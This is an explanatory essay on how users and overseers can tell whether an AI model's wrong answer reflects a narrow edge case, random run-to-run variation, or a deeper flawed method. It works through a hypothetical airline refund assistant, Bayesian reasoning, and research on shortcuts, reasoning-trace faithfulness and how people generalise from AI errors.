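# Telling an isolated AI failure from a deeper one: what users can infer and what a view of the model's reasoning adds

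## What separates an edge-case failure from deeper unreliability?

An AI model that handles thousands of requests correctly will still get some wrong. A person who sees a wrong answer has to judge whether the model fails only on a rare kind of request or has a fault in how it handles the whole task, which would put ordinary requests at risk too. Software engineers call the rare kind an edge case, such as the date 29 February in a booking system that works the rest of the year. The judgment is harder with language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI assistants, because nobody wrote out the procedure they follow and the same request can get different answers on different days.

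Suppose an airline has put such an assistant in charge of refunds. A customer cancels a trip and is owed $412 under the airline's written rules, but the assistant pays $371. The booking was a little unusual because the customer had paid the fare in euros and the baggage fee in dollars, had already changed the return date once, and was travelling with a child.

Explanation A is that the assistant fails only on bookings paid in two currencies. These make up 2% of bookings, and it gets half of them wrong, perhaps by using the wrong day's exchange rate. Explanation B is that the assistant never applies the refund rule and instead estimates each refund from similar cases. It gets 1% of bookings wrong, whatever their kind, so it is a coincidence that this one was paid in two currencies. Explanation C is that the assistant got this booking wrong by chance and would get it right on a second run.

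An edge-case failure, such as explanation A, has a cause that affects only a narrow, describable set of inputs. Testers use the word "slice" for a set of inputs that share a stated feature, such as bookings paid in two currencies. Deeper unreliability, as in explanation B, is a fault in how the model handles a whole kind of task, so ordinary inputs can fail too. Run-to-run variation, as in explanation C, means the same model gives different results when it receives the same input again.

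These definitions classify failures by cause, not frequency. Explanations A and B both produce a wrong refund on 1% of bookings, and Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that you can't tell from an accuracy figure whether a system fails predictably on particular tasks or randomly at the same rate. The rate can also change while the cause stays the same. If a third of customers on a new route paid in two currencies, explanation A would mean a wrong refund for one customer in six, but the fault and its remedy would be the same.

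The remedy depends on the cause. If the assistant fails only on refunds involving two currencies, the customer can take those to a human clerk and keep using the assistant for everything else. If the assistant is estimating refunds, setting aside the two-currency ones won't help, and the customer should stop relying on it. If the error was chance, asking for the calculation again is enough. A customer who blames the currencies when the assistant is really estimating will go on accepting wrong refunds on single-currency bookings. A customer who blames estimating when the currencies are the problem will give up a tool that works on 98% of cases.

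*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests language models in a setting very close to this example. The models work as service agents for an invented airline with 2,000 reservations, under a written policy that includes rules on combining payment methods. The booking software enforces some of the rules, for instance by rejecting a payment method missing from the customer's profile. The model must apply others itself, such as working out from membership tier and cabin class how many bags a customer must pay for. The refund example assumes a rule that the software doesn't enforce.

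Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) tested Explanation B in *Case-Based or Rule-Based* by training small language models to add two numbers between 0 and 99. When they held back a random selection of sums for the test, the models scored 100%. Then they held back every sum in which both numbers lay between 40 and 60, which is 441 of about 10,000. A model that had learned the rule for addition should have done just as well on these, but accuracy dropped sharply. This suggests that the models had been relying on similar sums they had seen in training. The main model was GPT-2, which is now very old, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often current systems do this. It does show that a model can get a perfect score on an ordinary test without having learned the rule.

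### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. It uses all the text so far to score every token in a fixed vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. A separate routine picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) give a toy example of a refund-support agent with four possible next steps. Their invented scores give it a 64% chance of looking up the order, 20% of passing the case to a human, 14% of asking the customer a question and 2% of denying the request. A routine that always takes the most likely step looks up the order every time, while one that draws at random according to these probabilities will, about once in fifty runs, refuse a customer it would otherwise have helped. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens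 the odds. Halving it from the standard value raises the chance of looking up the order to 87%, and doubling it lowers the chance to 45%. One unlucky draw early on can change the rest of the conversation, which is how explanation C comes about.

Turning off the random draw does not eliminate all variation. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 analysis from the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes most of the remaining variation to how busy the servers are. A server processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order can give a slightly different total, which can change which token the model picks when two have nearly equal scores.

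A second run may also differ because the input has changed without the customer knowing. That input can include the airline's instructions, retrieved policy pages and database query results. If the exchange rate in the database has changed since the morning, the model will receive different input even when the customer types the same words.

Many current models also generate a long stretch of working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. It is generated token by token like any other text, and the answer then builds on it. In the refund case, the trace is the obvious place to look. It might contain a conversion at the wrong day's rate (explanation A), a remark that similar bookings got about $370 (explanation B), or an arithmetic slip that the next run would not repeat (explanation C). Whether a trace can show which explanation is right depends on its faithfulness,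 meaning how far it reflects what actually determined the answer.

### When the causes mix

Statisticians have a standard way to separate chance from steady error, and Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, apply it to language models. They put the same question to the same model, usually at least 30 times, and split the error in two:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the tendency to get the same wrong result every time, and variance is how much results differ between runs. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. For the refund customer, this distinction can isolate explanation C, but it can't separate A from B, because a wrong exchange rate and a bad estimate can each produce the same error on every run.

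Even explanation C can't always be separated from the others. Suppose the assistant gets half of the two-currency bookings wrong. If it fails whenever the customer paid the larger sum in euros, a second run will repeat the error. But if every two-currency booking has an even chance of failing on each run, the failure is both an edge-case failure and run-to-run variation, and a customer who tries again and gets $412 will wrongly blame the whole problem on bad luck. Variation does cluster in this way. *ARIA* (2026), a study of an AI agent that tests car infotainment systems, reports results for six test scenarios, each run five times. Three gave the same outcome every time. Another, which required the agent to go through several menus, produced all three possible outcomes, though most of the variation across the study came from runs that stopped before reaching a verdict.

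Deeper unreliability can also look like an edge case. Someone who saw only the failures of Hu and colleagues' arithmetic models would have thought the models had trouble with numbers around 50. This would be true but misleading, because the models relied on nearby examples for all numbers, and the missing examples happened to be around 50. The two-currency bookings could be similar, since an assistant that estimates from past cases will do worst where it has few of them.

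A model may also apply a rule on one run and a shortcut on the next. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave models puzzles made of coloured grids and asked for both the solution and the rule behind it. The intended rule for one puzzle was to pick the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 got the right answer but gave a convoluted rule about sorting the least frequent colour codes and taking the second smallest. About 27% of the correct solutions from OpenAI's o3 came with a rule that was wrong or that missed the intended idea, compared with about 7% for people. When the researchers ran a subset of the puzzles three times, the type of rule stayed the same across all three runs in only 54 to 56% of cases. These models date from 2025, and a model may not have used the rule it stated, although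 the solutions matched the stated rules in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked. A model can even use a rule and a shortcut in the same answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes research which found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining something like a lookup table with actual calculation.

All this limits what a customer can learn from running the assistant again. If the answer changes, the customer knows that the results vary, but not whether they vary on every booking or only on some. Getting the same answer again makes chance a less likely cause, but doesn't show that the amount is correct. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that consistent behaviour generally went with correct answers, but not on the hardest questions, where the answer was wrong in 52 of the 61 cases in which a model behaved consistently.

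What the customer compares also matters. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) repeatedly sent agents identical requests and found that they mostly used the same software tools in the same order (a consistency score of 0.87 out of 1), while the values they passed to those tools varied more (0.69). Varying values did not predict failure in those tests, but a refund amount is one of these values and has only one correct figure.

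### Who can see the process

The provider, the airline and the customer see very different amounts of the refund assistant's workings. The provider, the company that runs the model, holds its weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine its output, and can record the full reasoning trace. The airline is the deployer, which builds a product on the model. It wrote the assistant's instructions and can store every database query and every amount. The customer, who is the user, sees the conversation, the payment and perhaps a reasoning summary, a shortened version of the trace, usually written by another model. In Yao and colleagues' test, the simulated customer likewise cannot see what passes between the agent and the booking software.

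Opacity is a user's inability to see or follow the process that produced an output. Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the machine "thinks"* traces it to three sources, all of which apply here. The first is secrecy, since the provider keeps the weights private and the airline does not publish its instructions. The second is lack of expertise, since most customers could understand little of a record of database queries even if the airline gave them one. The third is scale. Machine learning adjusts enormous numbers of values at once, and the result does not follow steps that a person could trace and understand, even with full access and the right training.

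The philosopher Paul Humphreys had already given a stricter definition of opacity, for computer simulations, in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). On his definition, a process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the parts that bear on whether the result deserves belief. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all of those elements. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) applies the definition to AI and stresses that opacity is always relative to someone, so the refund assistant can be opaque to the customer but much less opaque to the airline.

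Relevance also depends on who is asking. In Humphreys's example, one reader needs a step in a mathematical proof as part of the justification, while another finds it too trivial to mention. The customer with the wrong refund needs to know whether the currency conversion caused the error and whether the assistant applied a rule, but almost nothing else about the model.

Philosophers have since argued over the definition. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, finds it too narrow. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, objects that Humphreys and Burrell often trace opacity to the limits of the person looking, and argues that some opacity in machine learning does not come from those limits. Humphreys later wrote of "representational opacity" in neural networks. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) explains this as nobody being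 able to tell how the model represents its subject. That kind of opacity bears directly on the choice between explanations A and B. Even if disclosure ended the secrecy and training supplied the missing expertise, an engineer at the provider with every number in the model still could not tell from them whether the model had learned a refund rule or a knack for estimating.

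## Why can the answers alone not settle which it is?

A refund from the assistant is evidence about the kind of fault it has to the extent that the refund is more likely under one explanation than under the other. For a user who sees only the amounts, that difference may be small or zero.

### When a deep fault fails more often

Suppose an office manager cancels a lot of staff trips and checks every refund against the airline's rules. We can start with an easier case than explanations A and B, in which a narrow fault would make 1% of refunds wrong and a deep one 10%. At first, the manager thinks there is an 80% chance that the fault is narrow and a 20% chance that it is deep. The assistant then gets nine refunds right and the tenth wrong.

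Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence comes in. The manager takes the starting belief in each fault and multiplies it by the chance of seeing nine right refunds and then a wrong one if the assistant has that fault:

narrow fault: 0.80 × 0.99⁹ × 0.01 = 0.0073

deep fault: 0.20 × 0.90⁹ × 0.10 = 0.0077

The new belief in the narrow fault is its share of the total, 0.0073 / (0.0073 + 0.0077), or about 49%.

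The calculation is quicker with odds, which start at 4 to 1 in favour of the narrow fault. Each correct refund multiplies the odds by 1.1 (0.99 divided by 0.90), and each wrong refund divides them by ten.

| What the manager has seen | Odds on a narrow fault | Belief in a narrow fault |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Nine correct refunds | 9.4 to 1 | 90% |
| Then one wrong refund | 0.94 to 1 | 49% |
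| Then 10 more correct | 2.4 to 1 | 71% |
| 24 more correct | 9.3 to 1 | 90% |
| 32 more correct | 19.9 to 1 | 95% |

A correct refund is only weak evidence against the deep fault, because an assistant with that fault would also get nine out of ten refunds right. It takes about 24 correct refunds to offset the evidence from one wrong one, and 32 in a row to make the manager 95% confident that the fault isn't deep. An assistant with the deep fault would still get 32 refunds right in a row about 3% of the time.

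The starting belief also matters a great deal. A manager who began at 50% would be at 19% after the same ten refunds, and one who began at 95% would still be at 82%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, which is about possible events that have not yet occurred in the data, warns that starting beliefs meant to be neutral can lead to conflicting advice, and recommends using all the available information instead.

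Whether or not people reason anything like this after a failure, the calculation works only because the deep fault fails more often.

### When both fail equally often

Explanations A and B both make 1% of refunds wrong, A by failing on half of the 2% of bookings paid in two currencies. For a booking picked at random, a correct refund therefore multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.99, and a wrong one multiplies them by 0.01/0.01, both of which equal 1. After 10,000 random bookings and 100 wrong refunds, a manager who has only counted the errors will believe what they believed at the start.

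The manager can do better by noting which bookings went wrong. Under A every wrong refund is on a two-currency booking, while under B only one in 50 is. If the manager already suspected currencies, a first wrong refund on a two-currency booking would favor A by 50 to 1. Without that suspicion the evidence is weaker, because most bookings are unusual in some way. Suppose the manager can think of fifty features that might cause trouble, each found in 2% of bookings and all equally suspect. The belief in a narrow fault is then split evenly among fifty possible faults, so the currency fault gets only a fiftieth of it, which cancels the 50 to 1. If the booking has three of these features, the odds on a narrow fault triple, but the manager can't tell which of the three is responsible.

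Another wrong refund on a two-currency booking would be much stronger evidence, because the manager would already suspect that having two currencies causes the error. But at an error rate of 1%, the manager would have to wait an average of 100 bookings for the next wrong refund.

Choosing the bookings is far quicker. The manager takes five different two-currency bookings, works out the correct refund for each, and compares it with what the assistant pays. The chance that all five are right is 0.5⁵, or 3%, under A and 0.99⁵, or 95%, under B. A manager who started at even odds would therefore be 97% confident in B after five correct refunds. Two or more errors would strongly favour A, because the chance of that is 81% under A and about one in a thousand under B. Exactly one error would favour A by only about 3 to 1, so the manager would need to run a few more tests.

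So five well-chosen bookings can do what 10,000 random ones could not, but the manager doesn't know which feature to test. The manager could test five bookings for each of the fifty features, but that would take 250 tests, and if B is right, two or three of the fifty groups will probably contain an error by chance.

A view of the assistant's reasoning could shorten this search. If the trace for the wrong refund shows a conversion at the wrong day's rate, the manager can check currencies first, with five tests. Even an incomplete or partly inaccurate trace can help in this way, because following a false lead takes only five tests. A trace that quotes the refund rule correctly and then gives the wrong total would help much less, because the manager still wouldn't know which bookings to try.

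### What a clean record is worth

Many users have never caught the assistant in an error and want to know how much that should reassure them. Statisticians have a shortcut for this called the rule of three. If n independent trials produce no failures, then with 95% confidence the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who have yet to see a particular complication.

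The rule estimates how high the failure rate could be before a clean record would be surprising. If the rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n once n is above 30. The manager therefore needs 300 correct refunds in a row to show that the assistant gets fewer than 1% wrong. After only nine correct refunds, the error rate could still be as high as 28%, a figure calculated exactly because the approximation is too rough for so few.

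The number of trials needed climbs quickly as the target failure rate falls. A bound of one in a million takes three million trials without a failure. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* concludes that life-critical software would need an impractical amount of testing. A refund assistant doesn't need to be that reliable, but ordinary use falls short of the rule's assumptions in several ways.

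The trials have to resemble the cases the user cares about. Littlewood and Wright describe operational testing of software, in which the test cases have the same statistical properties as those in real use. One person's bookings are not a random sample of this kind. If the company's staff always fly the same domestic routes, the manager may see 3,000 correct refunds, none of them for a two-currency booking. The manager then learns a good deal about domestic trips but nothing about the first trip abroad. The record is also weaker evidence than its size suggests, because cancellations of nearly the same trip are not independent trials.

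Failures are also counted only if someone notices them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a framework for assessing the harms of medical treatments, advises asking how thoroughly harms were looked for before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. Most travellers don't recalculate their refunds. If a user would notice only one wrong refund in five, then 300 refunds without a complaint put the error rate below 5%, not below 1%.

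The assistant also has to stay the same throughout the count. A manager who cancels two trips a month would need more than twelve years to collect 300 refunds, and the provider will have replaced the model many times by then. Strictly, each replacement resets the count to zero. After a failure, the manager can restart the count but, unlike a software engineer, can't remove the fault. Littlewood and Wright explain that engineers of safety-critical software usually have to find and remove the fault before starting a new failure-free run.

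Some engineers reject this kind of calculation for software. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, dispute the claim that software fails at random in the way hardware does, and note that some safety standards accept the statistical methods while others reject them. A conventional program with a bug will fail every time it receives an input that triggers the bug. Defenders of the calculation usually reply that the inputs themselves arrive by chance, since nobody knows which booking will come next. Language models add a second source of chance, the random draw of each token, so the objection has less force for them. The objection still shows why the rule depends so heavily on the mix of cases.

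### Right answers from a wrong method

Even a long and representative record of correct answers doesn't show how the model reached them. The standard example is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was actually reading his questioners' subtle facial expressions and could not answer without seeing a face. As long as the questioner stood in view, no one could tell this from his answers.

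*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers, a neural network and an older type of system, that recognised horses in a well-known collection of 9,963 photographs. Both had excellent test scores. The researchers then computed heatmaps showing which parts of each picture had contributed most to the decision. For the neural network, these were the horse and its rider. For the older system, the heatmap was often brightest in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a previously unnoticed tag naming their source. Because the test pictures came from the same collection, the shortcut worked on them too.

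The researchers confirmed the suspicion by editing pictures. When they cut the tag out of horse pictures, the older classifier's decision became much weaker, while the neural network's barely changed. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". This is the same procedure as the manager's five bookings, with the heatmap showing where to look. The neural network also used a shortcut. It recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding that software had added to make the pictures square. The researchers missed this when they inspected the heatmaps by eye and found it only with an automated analysis.

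A shortcut like the source tag can be blamed on the data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) described a problem that remains even when the data are sound. They call a training process underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on the usual test. Developers then can't use that test to choose between the models, and arbitrary details determine which one they get.

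To show this, the researchers trained 50 image classifiers identically except for the random numbers used in training. All 50 scored close to 75.9% on the standard test, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of the test pictures, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A model's score on the standard test was a poor predictor of its score on altered pictures. The researchers found a similar pattern in ten systems that detect eye disease from photographs of the retina. Two of these systems gave probabilities that matched reality almost equally well on the four camera types used in training, but one did clearly better than the other on a fifth. The evidence from a skin-disease classifier was weaker, because chance could explain most of the variation between skin types.

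These are old systems, and larger models may differ less from one another. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared language models trained from different random starting points. Late in training, the larger models grew more alike in the probabilities they gave to the next word, while the smaller ones never did. Agreement came sooner and more reliably for common words than for rare ones, so two models that agree on ordinary inputs may still differ on unusual ones. Because of underspecification, an updated model with the same published score may fail on different inputs than the old one did.

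Checking only final answers can also miss flaws in a language model's written working. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) examined 10,734 reasoning traces from three small models and judged the reasoning to be flawed in 50 to 69% of correct answers, depending on the model, though these figures also depend on the cut-off for "flawed". *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes a manual check by Mahdavi and colleagues of answers to 455 problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad. When OpenAI's o3-mini got the final answer right, its full solution was correct only 14.3% of the time, and for DeepSeek R1 the figure was zero. Current models are much better at mathematics, so these rates are out of date. Flawed working also doesn't prove that the model used a flawed method, because the working may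 not show how it reached the answer.

### A model that predicted orbits without the law of gravity

The most thorough test of this kind comes from astronomy, where the correct method is known. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus. He could predict their positions very accurately but could not explain why they moved that way. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravity, which also applies to problems unrelated to planets.

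In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether an AI model trained only to predict orbits would learn Newton's law of gravity. They simulated 10 million solar systems and recorded each as a sequence of positions, spaced either a week or six months apart. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position. The model had 109 million weights, which is small by current standards.

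Judging by its answers, the model had learned how orbits work. On solar systems outside its training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that assumes the planet doesn't move.

To find out what the model had learned, the researchers made up 100 new tasks and further trained a copy of it on a few examples of each. With so few examples, they reasoned, a model must fill the gaps using whatever it has already learned. The correct answers depended in a simple way on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which determine a planet's future motion under Newton's laws. A model that relied on those laws should have treated two orbits alike when these quantities were alike. Instead, the model often gave different answers for very similar orbits and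 similar answers for very different ones.

They next asked it for the force of gravity itself. For the planets of our own solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points and had the model predict the rest, which it did poorly. They then trained it on the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law implied by its predictions. The correct law says that force is proportional to the two masses multiplied together and divided by the square of the distance:

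F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

The researchers ran the search on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them correct. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)). Three of the formulas did not include distance.

A failure like this could mean that the test was too hard or that the formula search didn't work. To check, the researchers gave a very simple prediction method the true masses, positions and velocities and put its predictions through the same search. The search recovered Newton's law in all five samples. They also tried an easier version of the test in which every system had two bodies of similar mass, and the transformer did no better.

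The same study found a milder case in the board game Othello. Models trained on records of games chose a legal next move more than 99% of the time. When the researchers trained one further to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the legal moves on its reconstructed board frequently matched those on the real one. The model seemed to have tracked only as much of the board as it needed to choose a legal move.

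It is less certain how far this applies to the systems people use. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study*, a commentary on the experiment, objects to calling the orbit model a "foundation model", a term normally used for large models with broad training and many uses. Vafa and colleagues did run a small test on three commercial models, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received the positions of a planet in five solar systems, along with the force at 10 of 450 points, and had to fill in the remaining forces. Most of the results were poor, but the researchers had not told the models that the numbers were forces, and all three models are now old.

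A more serious objection concerns what the experiment proves. Liu, in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, points out that people can predict where a ball will land without solving Newton's equations, and that several methods can work equally well on one task. On this view, a model that predicts orbits from their shape has learned Kepler's method, which is a valid way to predict them.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, tested the idea by training their own models on simplified orbits and varying how many past positions each model could use. When a model used 100 positions, the researchers could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly from its internal values, and the force of gravity less well. When it used only two, they could read the force almost perfectly and the ellipse less well. The models that used 100 positions also made more accurate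 forecasts. Anyone choosing on accuracy alone would therefore have picked Kepler's method, even if they wanted a model that had worked out the force.

Liu and colleagues also examined the original model and found that it had only a rough internal map of space. They trace this to how Vafa and colleagues divided the coordinates into 7,000 steps, which the model at first treats as unrelated symbols. They got models that had clearly learned the ellipses only after fixing this problem. The original model may therefore have used something cruder than either Kepler's method or Newton's.

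A model also doesn't necessarily use every quantity it can report. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained similar orbit models to estimate physical quantities alongside their predictions. Training on one quantity, angular momentum, improved the forecasts. But they found that a model can get better at estimating a physical quantity without its long-range forecasts becoming more reliable. In the refund example, an assistant that can recite the refund rule may not be applying it.

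Both sides accept that accurate predictions did not reveal the model's method. They disagree about whether using a different method from Newton's counts as a failure, which depends on what the model is used for next. The original model is reliable for predicting the positions of planets in simple solar systems but useless for calculating forces, and users could not have discovered this from any number of correct positions.

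Vafa and colleagues left the planets' pull on one another out of their simulations because it is tiny compared with the sun's. Without it, every planet follows a perfect ellipse, so Kepler's method and Newton's law give the same position for every planet in every simulated system, including the ones held back for testing. Answers on this data therefore could not distinguish the two methods. A tester would need a case where they give different positions, such as three bodies of similar mass pulling on one another, and would have to know enough about both methods to think of it.

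## How do people judge a model after seeing it fail?

A real user is more likely to form a general impression of what a model can do after seeing an answer or two. The office manager with the refunds instead gave two possible faults probabilities and revised them by Bayes' rule. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) set out to measure how people generalize from the answers they see. Their "human generalization function" describes what a person comes to believe about a model's answer to one question after seeing its answer to another.

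### What people infer from one answer

Each person in their survey first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. The person then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The researchers didn't name the model, so its reputation couldn't affect the estimates. The 16,347 questions came from two standard test sets and covered 79 tasks, including law, literature, arithmetic and tracking football players who swap positions.

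For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not revise their estimate. To avoid filling the survey with such pairs, the researchers ran it in stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would lead people to revise, and they favoured those pairs in the next stage. They collected 18,972 examples and set aside 492 for testing.

On the test pairs, BERT scored 0.81 at identifying which pairs changed people's beliefs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A simpler predictor, given only whether the model had answered the first question correctly, scored 0.60. People's revisions therefore follow a pattern, and much of that pattern depends on what the two questions are about. Wrong answers also had more effect than right ones. For random pairs, BERT estimated an average 46% chance of a revision after a wrong answer and 32% after a right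 one. This imbalance can be reasonable, since one wrong refund should also change the office manager's beliefs more than one correct refund.

These beliefs can lead to errors when people use them to decide what to give a model. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models that never make a mistake in arithmetic. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. A user who has worked out the first model's limits gives it only arithmetic and gets no wrong answers. A user who has watched the second model solve multivariable problems may trust it with all three subjects, and if they come up equally often, a third of the answers will be wrong. The second model therefore does worse on the questions its user picks, even though it is at least as good as the first on every question.

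To see whether real models have this problem, the researchers compared eight of them, using BERT's predictions in place of people's beliefs. If a person believes with probability b that the model will get a question right, the score for that question is

b, if the model gets it right

α × (1 − b), if the model gets it wrong

where α is the weight placed on wrong answers. Setting α to 1 suits a person who will use the model whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. Setting it to 99 suits one who insists on 99% confidence. The researchers then averaged the scores and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, came first with 0.569 when α was 1 and last with 0.379 when α was 99.

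Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes are serious. The evidence for ranking the models this way is thin, because at the highest weight on wrong answers, all eight scored between 0.379 and 0.392 on a sample of 500 pairs. At that weight, the score depends almost entirely on how doubtful people were about the questions a model went on to miss. The figures imply that, for every model, people were a little over 60% confident about those questions. The models are also long out of date. But the argument about the two imaginary models doesn't depend on these eight, and it applies whenever users choose tasks by guessing at a model's limits.

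### Why the usual inference misleads

People have good reason to generalise from failures as they do, because it works when they judge other people. Suppose strong students miss an easy question 2% of the time and weak students 30%, while strong students miss a hard question 50% of the time and weak students 90%. Weak students are then 15 times as likely as strong ones to miss the easy question but less than twice as likely to miss the hard one, so missing the easy question is much stronger evidence that a student is weak. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this reasoning the Ability Model. It assumes that everyone finds the same questions hard, so that one level of ability explains all of a person's results.

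A language model may not find the same problems hard that people do. Dreyfuss and Raux gave ChatGPT 3.5 a set of 414 school mathematics problems. It got 82% right, against 67% for the average person, but its mistakes had no relation to how hard people found a problem. Participants still expected it to do worse on the problems people found harder. For each 10-point increase in the percentage of people who failed a problem, they lowered their forecast of success by 6.5 points for another person and by 3.2 points for ChatGPT, where the right adjustment was zero. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT after seeing it fail an easy problem than a hard one.

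Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, so these figures describe a system that few people still use. The participants' reasoning would be sound for a model that failed more often on problems that people find harder. A user who has seen one or two failures can't tell whether their model is like that.

Someone who assumes a model has a single level of ability is also unlikely to see a failure as an edge case. If the refund assistant gets a simple-looking booking wrong, they will think it is poor in general, and if it handles a complicated one, they will trust it with the rest. In another of Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments, participants made 60 choices between a person and an AI and saw each time whether their pick had succeeded. People did better on the easy problems (78% against 66%) and the AI did much better on the hard ones (66% against 23%), so the best policy was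 to give the easy problems to the person and the hard ones to the AI. By the end, 34% of participants were giving every problem to the AI when it had a name and appeared to type its answers, compared with 15% when it was presented as a black box. The groups had fewer than 60 people each, but the result fits with *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), an experiment in which people expected an AI's different abilities to be correlated even after seeing evidence that they were not.

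People also judge a model by how strange its mistakes look. Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 current or expecting parents wrong answers that a parenting chatbot had actually given. All the answers were equally useless, but some were misunderstandings a person might make and others were not. If a parent asked which car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install one would be a natural mistake, and advice on baby food would be an odd one. Of those who saw the more natural mistakes, 49% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the odder ones. The chatbot was highly accurate overall, so the oddness of its mistakes was a poor guide to how often it made them.

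Later experiments suggest that this extra penalty for odd or easy mistakes is modest. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated an AI that had to spot people near railway tracks. Missing someone who was barely visible lowered its rating by about 30 points, and missing someone easy to see lowered it by about 12 more. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, found no clear extra penalty in people's behavior. Their 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. They then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. Those who had seen it fail on simple diagrams bid 23 cents on average and the others bid 25 cents, but chance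 could explain the difference. Those who had seen the simple failures did lower their general expectations of AI slightly more.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that participants could easily spot both patterns of failure and so knew roughly what to expect from the tool. A refund customer who has seen only one wrong payment has no such pattern to judge from.

### Failures that leave no sign

People in all these experiments were told when the model had failed, but in ordinary use they have to notice for themselves. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) examined 100,000 English-language chats from WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users agreed to share in return for free ChatGPT access. They judged that 62,557 of the chats contained a failure. In 79% of those, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. Another 12% of the failures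 were visible, and the remaining 9% were mixed.

They sorted the invisible failures into eight types, and one chat can belong to several:

| Type | What happens |
|---|---|
| Confidence trap | The model states something false without hedging, and the user accepts it |
| Silent mismatch | The model pursues a different goal from the user's, and neither remarks on it |
| Drift | The conversation wanders away from what the user wanted |
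| Death spiral | The user keeps asking or correcting, and the model keeps giving much the same answer |
| Contradiction unravel | The model contradicts its earlier statements without acknowledging it |
| Walkaway | The user leaves without a solution and without complaining |
| Partial recovery | The conversation gets past an error, but the user gets only part of what they wanted |
| Mystery failure | The user doesn't get what they wanted, and no other type explains why |

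The walkaway was the most common, and it shows that a user can still have noticed an "invisible" failure. A customer who sees that a refund is wrong and phones the airline instead of arguing with the assistant leaves the same transcript as one who never checks. In 63% of the chats, the user sent only one message and so never replied to the answer. Among longer chats, half of the failures were invisible, which is a better guide to how often users let a mistake pass when they have the chance to object.

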